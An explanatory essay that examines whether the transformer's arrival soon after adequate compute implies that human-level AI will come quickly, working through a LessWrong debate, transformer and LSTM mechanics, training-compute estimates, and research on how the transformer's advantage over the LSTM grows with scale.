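# Does the transformer's arrival show that computing power and money will soon bring human-level AI?

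## The argument and the terms needed to follow it

The transformer is the neural-network design behind today's large language models, which write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Eight researchers working at Google published it in 2017. Some people who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) think the transformer appeared about as soon as computers were powerful enough to make it useful. Because computing power and money are now plentiful, they expect whatever AI still lacks to appear soon as well, leading to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

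### An exchange in February 2025

The shortest version of the argument is a two-sentence comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who forecast AI. It appeared under Rafael Harth's post *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025), which argues that human-level AI will probably take more than ten years.

Harth divided intellectual work between two parts of the mind. An unconscious "thought generator" supplies the thoughts that pop into a person's head, and a "thought assessor" weighs them deliberately. He argued that language models have a generator but no specialised assessor, which leaves them weak at sequential reasoning, where every step depends on the one before and nobody can guess the answer in one go. The newest models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, compensated by writing out a chain of steps, checking the result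 and trying again if it failed. Harth rated them at about four consecutive steps, though he admitted that the numbers on his scale were arbitrary. He thought human-level AI would have to outdo what a smart person can figure out in ten years, and he guessed that it was perhaps fifteen years away. Models have since carried out much longer chains of work than he credited them with.

A commenter who writes as Dirichlet-to-Neumann was unconvinced, arguing that researchers had developed the transformer basically as soon as they had the computing power to make it useful. If human-level AI requires a thought assessor, and the field knows this and has billions in funding to build one, the commenter wrote, "I don't expect this to be that hard".

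David Manheim reached a similar view for a different reason. He accepted that Harth might have found the right gap, but thought it very implausible that closing it would be so much harder than every other part of the problem that AI companies would need a decade. He expected progress to follow curves like those of the other capabilities they had developed once they started working on it.

In reply, Harth supposed that a thought assessor is as hard to invent as the thought generator was, and that human-level AI needs one, though he called neither assumption obvious. He then asked how long the transformer took to invent. The same invention can look slow or almost instant depending on when the count starts. Counting from 1956, when AI research began, gives 61 years. Harth did not believe that answer, but he also did not believe the count should start in 2019, when AI first somewhat resembled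 general AI.

Another commenter, AnthonyC, argued that calendar time was the wrong measure. He said leading companies could raise tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, so that within a couple of years investment in AI would match or exceed all previous investment in the field. Much of that would go into physical infrastructure. But if researchers identified one likely bottleneck, he expected companies to hire people in every field that might help, including mathematics, neurobiology and philosophy. Most of the money might be wasted, but he thought investors would not care because the potential reward was so large.

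Another commenter argued that transformers already handle games and images as well as language, and that the human brain does not use two completely different architectures, so there is no clear reason a transformer couldn't learn to assess thoughts. Harth replied that he believes the brain does use two very different algorithms, but conceded that he had not tried to justify this in the post. This matters because if transformers can learn to assess thoughts, there is no further invention to wait for, and the date of the last one hardly matters.

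### The transformer and the network it replaced

Both networks treat text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words that the network represents as lists of numbers. They differ in how information moves from one token to another.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997. It is a recurrent network: it reads a sequence in order and feeds its own previous state back in at every step. In its usual form it keeps a running store, the cell state *c*, and updates the store by the rule

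cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ

where cₜ₋₁ is the store after the previous token and zₜ is the new material from the current one. The two multipliers, fₜ and iₜ, are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates afresh at each step. One sets how much of the old store survives and the other how much new material enters. A further gate controls how much of the store goes on to the output. Because the old store carries over by addition, the training signal can travel back through many steps without fading to nothing, as it had tended to do in earlier recurrent networks.

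LSTMs were the leading method for generating text until 2017. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the LSTM's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, describes three of their limitations. An LSTM has trouble revising a stored value when it later encounters a better one. It must also compress all the preceding text into a small memory, which makes it poor at predicting rare words. Finally, it cannot process a text in parallel, because the gates at each step depend on the network's output at the previous step. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are available.

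Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the recurrence. A transformer relates tokens to one another directly, by an operation called attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up, and turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. The token's new representation is the average of all the values under those weights. In "Anna dropped the vase and it broke", the network can give "vase" a large weight when it works out what to do with "it". For a whole text at once the formula is

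Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, dₖ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls.

During training, the hardware can process all the tokens of a text in parallel within each layer, because the full text is already available and the network only has to keep each token's computation from using later tokens. A trained transformer still writes one token at a time. Attention compares each token with every token in the text, so a text of 1,000 tokens involves a million pairs, and doubling the length quadruples that number. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that an attention layer still needs less arithmetic than a recurrent one for texts as short as the sentences used in translation.

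They tested the design on machine translation. Their smaller model beat every published English-to-German system, including ensembles (several models combined), and used roughly a twentieth of the computation of the best earlier ensemble. It fell short of the best earlier systems from English to French, where only their larger model beat them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports measurements showing that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run.

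### Counting compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train its final version. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate it.

One goes by the hardware: multiply the training time by the number of chips and by the speed of each. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model for 12 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and credited each with 9.5 trillion FLOP a second. Twelve hours are 43,200 seconds, so

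43,200 × 8 × 9.5 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about three billion billion operations.

The other way is to count the operations the model itself requires. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for training transformers, which is about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

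The methods can give different results. For the larger 2017 model, Vaswani and colleagues estimated 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP from the hardware, while Epoch AI counted operations and got about 7 × 10¹⁸, less than a third as much. Idle hardware would explain the gap, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI advises assuming that large language models use about 30 per cent of a chip's peak speed in training, which is very nearly the ratio between the two figures. Any date for when computers became "powerful enough" for the transformer therefore rests on numbers that are uncertain by a factor of three.

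Training compute also leaves out the experiments that came first. Vaswani and colleagues report results for some twenty configurations of their network and credit one author with tuning and evaluating "countless model variants". Research compute is the computation used to find and test new methods, and it can be scarcer than training compute. A laboratory that can afford one training run of a given size may be unable to afford the hundred failed runs it would need to learn what to train.

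### AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will exist. It is most useful as a probability distribution, which gives the chance that human-level AI will exist by each of a series of dates. A single year gives less information. Harth's forecast of fifteen years is compatible with a one-in-three chance of human-level AI within ten years, and also with a one-in-twenty chance. A commenter under his post gave a median of about seven years for a strong form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human breadth. This means the commenter thought that strong form was equally likely to arrive before or after that point.

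AGI timelines change with the news. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 shortened many of them. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, so Harth was writing against the prevailing mood. In the second half of the year timelines lengthened again and became longer than they had been before the reasoning models came out.

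New evidence can affect forecasts for different dates differently. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2028. The evidence from 2025 had mixed effects on the forecast for 2033, because it made a steady, fast trend easier to believe in but the hoped-for leap had not come. The author thought most of the remaining paths to full automation before 2028 involved a breakthrough that breaks the trend. The argument from the transformer is about whether such breakthroughs arrive on demand.

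### Five premises and two conclusions

Dirichlet-to-Neumann's two sentences leave most of the reasoning unstated. Spelled out, and with AnthonyC's point about money added, it comes to this:

1. Timing. The transformer arrived about as soon as compute made it useful.
2. Cause. It arrived then because compute had been what was holding it back.
3. Generalisation. What is still missing will be found in the same way.
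4. Sufficiency. The compute it needs exists or soon will.
5. Money. Large funding aimed at a known gap shortens the search.

Therefore human-level AI will come soon. The comment gave no date; Harth's post supplies the ten years.

Premise 1 is the timing claim, which is a matter of historical record. Premise 2 adds that compute was the binding constraint, meaning that more compute would have brought the transformer sooner, while more of any other input, such as researchers, data or ideas, would not have. Premise 3 predicts a missing component, an ability or mechanism that human-level AI requires and current systems lack. Harth's thought assessor is one candidate.

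One step in the argument, the inference from premises 3 and 4, is deductive. If researchers find whatever is missing about as soon as compute allows it, and compute allows it now or will shortly, then they will find it soon. The deduction requires "whatever is missing" to mean everything that is missing. If human-level AI needs two new components, and work on one has to wait for the other, finding the first quickly would be little evidence that human-level AI will arrive soon.

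Everything else in the argument is inductive, meaning that the evidence can make the next claim more probable but cannot guarantee it. Going from premise 1 to premise 2 means inferring a cause from a date. We would expect a short wait between adequate hardware and the invention if compute had been the binding constraint, but the short wait could also be a coincidence. Other researchers had already combined attention with recurrent networks before Vaswani and colleagues used it alone, and that idea may have needed a few years to develop whatever the hardware. Going from premise 2 to premise 3 means generalising from one invention to another that nobody has yet made. The sample is small and includes only inventions that succeeded. A method that today's hardware could support but no one has thought of has no date of arrival, so it cannot appear in the record as a counterexample. Premise 5 depends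 on the past record of funded searches.

Let W be the number of years until there is enough compute for the missing component, and let L be the lag after feasibility, meaning the further years until somebody makes the component work. The time remaining is then W + L. According to premise 4, W is small. The first three premises are meant to show that L is small, and according to premise 5, money makes it smaller.

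The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that nobody can rule out human-level AI within ten years. It requires only a reasonable chance that W + L is less than ten, so premises 3 and 4 need only be realistic possibilities. The timing claim helps as a precedent, because a single short lag refutes the claim that lags are always long. The weak conclusion can hold even if premises 2 and 5 are false. Harth accepts it. He writes that short timelines "aren't impossible" and mentions two ways they could come true: sequential reasoning might turn out to be a single trick, or someone might find a more brain-like design.

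The strong conclusion is that human-level AI within ten years is more likely than not. It requires that premises 3 and 4 are probably both true. If the transformer's history is the reason for believing premise 3, then premises 1 and 2 must also hold, and premise 5 is needed if the lag would otherwise extend past the ten years. Harth already accepts the weak conclusion, so Dirichlet-to-Neumann disagrees with him only if the comment refers to the strong one.

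Manheim bases premise 3 on how AI capabilities in general have tended to improve once companies worked on them. His version of the argument does not depend on the transformer, so evidence that the transformer could have come ten years earlier would not affect it. His argument would fail if the missing component were unlike the capabilities that companies have improved so far.

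## When did computers become powerful enough for the transformer?

Dirichlet-to-Neumann wrote that researchers developed the transformer basically as soon as they had the computing power to make it useful. "Useful" could mean that computers were powerful enough to train some transformer, however small. It could also mean that they were powerful enough to train one that beat other methods at a job people care about, such as translation, or for very large training runs to repay their cost, as happened with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

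These standards give dates decades apart. A minicomputer from the 1970s can train a tiny transformer. Graphics cards from 2012 could have trained one that beat the English-to-German translation systems of early 2017, if anybody had known how to build it. Training runs as large as GPT-3's became feasible only around 2018. The timing claim is therefore roughly right for large-scale training but off by about five years for translation.

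### Training a transformer at all

*ATTN/11*, by the programmer dbrll, describes training a one-layer transformer with 1,216 parameters on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The transformer learned to reverse a row of eight digits. Attention suits this task because each digit's new position depends only on its original one. Training took 350 steps and five and a half minutes on a machine with 32 kilobytes of memory.

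An early version in Fortran would have needed about six and a half hours to train. dbrll cut the time by choosing a separate learning rate for each kind of layer, writing the program in assembly language, and looking up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that a 1960s IBM computer trained a transformer too. But dbrll describes the IBM as a target for an earlier, simpler network, and says the transformer might have taken a week on it.

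By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the whole run took about 20 million operations. The smaller of the two 2017 transformers took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by its inventors' estimate, about 160 billion times as many. A machine that could learn to reverse eight digits would have had no practical use in 1975. dbrll had also tested the arithmetic in modern software before writing the assembly version, so part of the trial and error took place on a modern computer.

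Neural networks took much longer to become useful. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training them with many processors at once. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he had expected 32 processors to be enough for impressive results. The field turned out to need about a million times more compute, and he estimates that it began to have enough between 2008 and 2010.

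### Beating other translation systems

Vaswani and colleagues compared their two models with the best translation systems of the time. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human's. Higher scores are better.

| System | English–German score | Training FLOP | English–French score | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google, 2016) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
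| ConvS2S (2017) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts (2017) | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base model | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big model | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Google's 2016 system, GNMT, took seven times as much compute to train for German translation as the base transformer and scored nearly three points lower. The big transformer took the same amount of compute as GNMT. For French, Google's ensemble used enough compute to train the big transformer 48 times. So in 2016 Google had far more hardware than the transformer required and was already using it for translation. It could have trained a transformer that year if it had known the design.

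In French, only the big model came out ahead. Its margin is unclear because Vaswani and colleagues give its score as 41.8 in their abstract and 41.0 in their discussion of results. At 41.0, it would still beat every non-ensemble model but lose to both ensembles.

All the figures in the table are hardware estimates, so they count a chip's idle time as working time. Recurrent networks such as GNMT tend to leave parallel chips idle. The transformer's advantage may therefore come partly from keeping chips busier, as well as from needing less arithmetic. This makes little difference to the date when computers became powerful enough, because a laboratory needs the chips for the whole training run either way.

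The compute was available before 2016 as well. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared the transformer with Seq2Seq, a recurrent English-to-French system that Google researchers built in 2014. The base transformer matched Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through training, with 61 times less compute. If the full transformer run used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, Seq2Seq must have used around 4 × 10¹⁹, enough to train about twelve base transformers. Some of the reduction in compute came from other things the field had learned in those three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer alone was worth nearly two years of progress in algorithms.

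### Could the hardware of 2012 have done it?

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, is a convenient test of how far back the date can go. Its inventors trained it in 2012 on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which people bought to play games. Each could do about 1.6 trillion operations a second at its peak. Suppose that in practice the cards managed a third of that. The base transformer would then have taken

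3.3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 1.6 × 10¹² × ⅓) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or about 36 days.

That is probably too long, because it allows for idle hardware twice. The figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ already includes the time the 2017 chips spent waiting, and the one-third then makes the same allowance for the 2012 cards. Counting the model's operations avoids this. The base model has 65 million parameters, and it trained for 100,000 steps. Each step covered about 25,000 tokens in the original language and 25,000 in the translation. Since the two languages mostly pass through different halves of the network, each parameter handled roughly 25,000 tokens a step:

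6 × 65 million × 25,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

At a third of peak speed, the two GTX 580 cards would have finished that computation in about 11 days. AlexNet had taken five or six days to train on them. A university laboratory could have tolerated even 36 days, and the cards had been on sale since late 2010.

Limited memory would have slowed training but not prevented it. The cards AlexNet used had 3 gigabytes each, compared with 16 on the chips of 2017. The parameters and the numbers the training method stores for each of them would have taken up about 1 gigabyte. The remaining memory would have been too small for a full share of each step's text, so the team would have had to process it in pieces and add up the results.

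Software in 2012 was also primitive. Researchers wrote much of their own code for graphics cards, whereas Vaswani and colleagues had their own library, which they credit with "massively accelerating" their research. Their data was 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences from a 2014 translation contest. A team in 2012 would have had fewer pairs, though plain text was already abundant. Dean told Patel that Google's translation group was using statistics from 2 trillion words by 2007.

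The largest obstacle was that nobody knew how to design a transformer, and attention is only one part of the design. The 2017 version also adds each layer's input back to its output (a residual connection) and then rescales the numbers (layer normalisation). Vaswani and colleagues cite papers from 2016 for both. Their training method, Adam, dates from 2014, and their way of splitting words into pieces dates from 2015.

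Some of these parts matter more than others. When Vaswani and colleagues left out label smoothing, a 2015 technique that discourages overconfident predictions, the score on their German development test fell only from 25.8 to 25.3. They did not report what happens without layer normalisation. Hernandez and Brown removed a closely related technique from an image-recognition network and could not get the network to learn at all, although they suspected that more careful starting values would have helped. A transformer built from the parts known in 2012 might have failed for similar reasons, and its builders might have concluded that the idea was bad.

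The computing needed for a single run is also a poor guide to how much was needed to find the design. Training the twenty configurations for which Vaswani and colleagues published results would have taken the two cards at least seven months, or two years if each configuration took 36 days. Their unpublished variants would have added to that.

The calculation therefore gives a date for the hardware alone. By that measure, the transformer became feasible in 2012 and arrived about five years later, in 2017. Counting from the day the cards went on sale, the lag was nearly seven years. Five years may be quick for science, but the dispute with Harth is about whether human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and a five-year lag would take up half that time.

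### Where the parts came from

The central idea of the transformer is older than AlexNet. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-invented the LSTM, described fast-weight networks, which store information by changing some of their own connections as they read. In today's terms, the network produces a key k and a value v for each input, multiplies them together and adds the result to a grid of connection strengths, W. Applying the grid to a query q then gives

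Wq = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q),

which is the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is attention without the softmax. It was about twenty-five years early, and Dean's estimate of a million-fold shortage of compute suggests why it changed little at the time.

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio first used attention for translation, adding it to a recurrent network. Attention let the network use any word of the original sentence as it produced the translation. In 2016 Jakob Uszkoreit, later one of the transformer's eight inventors, and three colleagues published a model that used attention without recurrence. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is an easier task than translation.

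Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention in translation too. Some people didn't expect much of the plan, including his father, whose research Google had funded. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions. Noam Shazeer proposed scaling the attention scores and running several attention operations in parallel, which the team found improved BLEU by nearly a point over a single operation.

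The transformer's designers had modern chips in mind. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design, explained that recurrent networks have trouble taking full advantage of these chips, which are much better at doing many things at once than at doing them in sequence. He reported that the transformer could make training up to ten times faster.

Shazeer told Patel that "the algorithms are following the hardware". Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move numbers around, which favours methods that do many calculations with each number they fetch. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes a billion multiplications but only two million input numbers. Most of a transformer's work is multiplying grids in this way.

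Other groups were also trying to reduce step-by-step computation. Vaswani and colleagues mention three designs from 2016 and 2017 with this aim. All three used convolution, in which each layer combines only neighbouring words, so linking two words takes more steps the further apart they are. One of them, ConvS2S, was the strongest competitor in the table above and came out a month before the transformer.

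So many people were working on parallel designs that somebody would probably have reached something like the transformer within a few years without Google's team. Shazeer half agreed when Patel asked him whether the invention was inevitable. He thought the idea was in the air, but added that "you need some group to go do it". The delay can also be measured from when the ideas behind the transformer arrived. It took three years from 2014, when researchers first had both adequate hardware and attention in a working translation system, and one year from Uszkoreit's model without recurrence. Dirichlet-to-Neumann's "as soon as" sounds much more natural with these dates, but that claim is about the wait after the compute arrived.

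### When large-scale training began to pay

The transformer of 2017 was a better translator. What made people think of human-level AI was the discovery that much larger versions could do many tasks nobody had trained them for, and GPT-3 was the model that made this widely known. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the six-operation rule gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

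Training GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times the estimated computation used to train the big transformer model of 2017. The eight chips that trained the 2017 model in three and a half days would have needed more than four centuries to train GPT-3 at 30 per cent of their peak speed.

Other branches of AI were approaching this scale earlier. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. AlexNet trained for five or six days, which at a third of its hardware's peak speed comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 300,000 times that is 1.5 × 10²³. So by 2018 the largest training runs used about half as much compute as GPT-3's. The systems they place near the top of the range include AlphaZero, which played board games, and OpenAI Five, which played a video game.

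Chips alone therefore do not explain why nobody built a language model of that size until 2020. Somebody also needed a reason to spend the money on language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tinkered in the hope of interesting results. In his account, everyone realised at once that they should build bigger models after GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Companies liked this low-risk way to invest, he said, because more data and compute would reliably give a better model, whereas research might give nothing.

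This version of the timing claim fits the record best. The transformer appeared in 2017, about a year before the largest training runs came close to GPT-3's size, so if anything it was slightly early. Another two years passed before anyone used it at that scale, and researchers spent part of that time finding out that doing so was worthwhile.

### GPT-2 on old hardware

Even the date of 2018 depends on the methods people had, as later efforts to match GPT-2, the model OpenAI built before GPT-3, show. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains an open-source project called nanochat, which includes a contest to train a model as good as GPT-2 in the shortest possible time. Models are judged by a score that combines 22 tests, on which GPT-2 gets 0.2565. On 29 January 2026 Karpathy reached 0.2585 with 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in about three hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A week later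 the record was 2.76 hours.

OpenAI's original run in 2019 took 32 of Google's AI chips a week and cost about $43,000, according to a note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reproduces. Karpathy's run cost about $73. The 600-fold saving comes partly from computing getting cheaper since 2019, which would not have helped anyone in 2012, so the FLOP figure is more useful than the cost for this question.

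With the methods of 2026, training something like GPT-2 takes about as much computation as Seq2Seq used in 2014, on the estimate above. Google's French ensemble of 2016 used 25 times as much, or about eight times as much after an allowance for idle chips. AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed about 470 days at a third of their peak speed, but forty such cards could have finished in just over three weeks if the work had divided evenly among them. A well-funded laboratory with these methods could therefore have trained something like GPT-2 several years before OpenAI did, perhaps as early as 2012.

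This would fail if the new methods mostly got more out of new chips, but there is some evidence that they don't. Many of nanochat's improvements came from an older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as they can. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the FLOP behind successive records from 2024 to 2026 and finds that almost all the gains from better algorithms came from needing fewer operations, which would have helped on old chips too.

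Training would still have been difficult on the old cards. Karpathy set his run to use 12 tokens per parameter, which together with the FLOP total implies a network of very roughly 800 million parameters. Stored at the usual precision of the time, the parameters alone would have filled a GTX 580's memory, leaving no room for the training itself. The team would have had to split the network across several cards and constantly pass numbers between them, which is slow. They would also have lacked the carefully filtered training text that people use now.

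Researchers in 2012 would also have needed far more computing power to find these methods than to use them. Thousands of people worked them out over most of a decade, on hardware far beyond anything available in 2012. But the example weakens the best version of the timing claim. Compute became sufficient for large language models around 2018 only with the training methods of 2018. With better methods, hardware from years earlier would have been enough, and nobody noticed at the time because those methods did not exist yet.

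## Why the transformer's advantage grows with compute

The amount of compute a better method saves can depend on how much a laboratory has. This is the best technical support for the timing claim. If the transformer was only slightly better than the LSTM in small experiments but far better in large ones, researchers with slow computers had little reason to look for it, and it became worth having as compute grew.

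Experiments confirm that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But the advantage is already about sevenfold in runs that a single 2012 gaming card could have finished in five hours. Scale therefore explains less of the delay than the timing claim requires.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss, tends to fall as a power of the training compute C. The formula aC^(−α) describes it well, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

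The compute-equivalent gain of a new method over an old one, f(C), is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute needed for the same result. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). Suppose the old method's reducible loss is aC^(−α) and the new method's is bC^(−β). The two match when

b(C/f)^(−β) = aC^(−α),

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β).

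If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with C, which makes the method a scale-dependent innovation.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimated these numbers for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. For the LSTM they found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and for a modern transformer b = 86.2 and β = 0.093. The formula then becomes

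f(C) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28,

which gives these values:

| LSTM's training FLOP | Transformer's FLOP for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. Only the top row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments, and the others depend on the same formula holding outside that range.

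The gain looks larger when the transformer is the baseline. A transformer would need only a twenty-sixth of the compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, whereas an LSTM would need about ninety times the compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### The experiments behind the formula

Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho's team fitted a statistical model to results from about 230 language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. It was unclear which inventions had produced such a large saving.

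Gundlach and colleagues first took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer parts one at a time, a procedure called ablation. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Rescaling the numbers before each attention step instead of after it cut the compute by a factor of 1.87. Using the Adam training method instead of a simpler one cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, made a difference of less than 5 per cent to the compute needed.

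The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold combined gain, but undoing all four at once showed a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much newer engines had contributed.

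They then trained families of models on the same web text, searching for good learning rates separately in each family. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. (The formula above gives slightly lower figures, probably because the published exponents are rounded.) At the compute levels of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

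A "retro" transformer, with the four later changes reversed, had an exponent of 0.089, nearly as high as the modern transformer's 0.093. So the growing advantage came almost entirely from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, rather than from later changes to the design.

To compare their results with the factor of 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and data adds another factor of 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using each tenfold increase in compute to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that parameters and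 data should grow at the same rate.

The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from changes whose benefit Gundlach and colleagues treat as the same at every scale. The largest is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, which they credit with a doubling based on other people's studies. All the changes together give a factor of about 3,360. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times larger, and the difference might come from better data, errors in the exponents, or many small inventions they did not test.

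On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer makes up 72 per cent of the total progress in methods over the period. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, that total might be only a factor of 20. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that hardware improved by a factor of 32 over ten years, so someone working at that scale would have gained more from better hardware than from better methods.

### Where the extra advantage comes from

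An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests a reason for the difference in exponents. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same passages of 1,024 tokens and compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting those in the tables that convert tokens into numbers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but were worse at predicting later tokens.

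The LSTM's small memory would explain why the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger transformers gained more from the preceding text than smaller ones did. If an LSTM cannot make the same use of a long passage, extra compute will improve it less.

The same pattern appears in speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained both kinds of network to predict the next moments of sound in recordings of people talking to voice assistants. The exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the reducible loss took about 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times as much with a transformer. The LSTM did better at small sizes, as the timing claim requires. But the transformer's advantage grew more slowly than it did for text. By the formula above, it rises by a factor of about 1.4 for every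 tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.9 in the MIT experiments.

### How far the extrapolation can go

The largest LSTM training run at MIT used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, counting six operations per parameter per token. The factor of 352 applies to a budget about 130,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, whose author also worked on the estimate of 22,000, describes an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude".

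Small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the total when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's 25 per cent smaller or larger, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to about 36,000. The switch to the transformer and the better division of compute still made up most of the total in every case, so the claim that scale matters is much better supported than any particular estimate of the total.

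The study's revision also suggests that those numbers are imprecise. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses the first version from November 2025, reports a total of 21,400. That total is higher partly because it runs to 2025 instead of 2023. The number the study was meant to explain is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that Ho's method may overstate progress by about a factor of ten, in which case 3,360 would be too high rather than too low.

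The LSTMs also had unusually small recurrent layers for their vocabulary. The models shared a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the widest LSTM represented each token by 384 numbers. The table of these numbers takes up 19.3 million of that LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside its table. The LSTM curve may therefore reflect the combination of a small recurrent layer and a huge vocabulary, and a larger recurrent layer might improve faster. Speech models have no vocabulary, so the smaller difference that Droppo and Elibol found may be a better guide.

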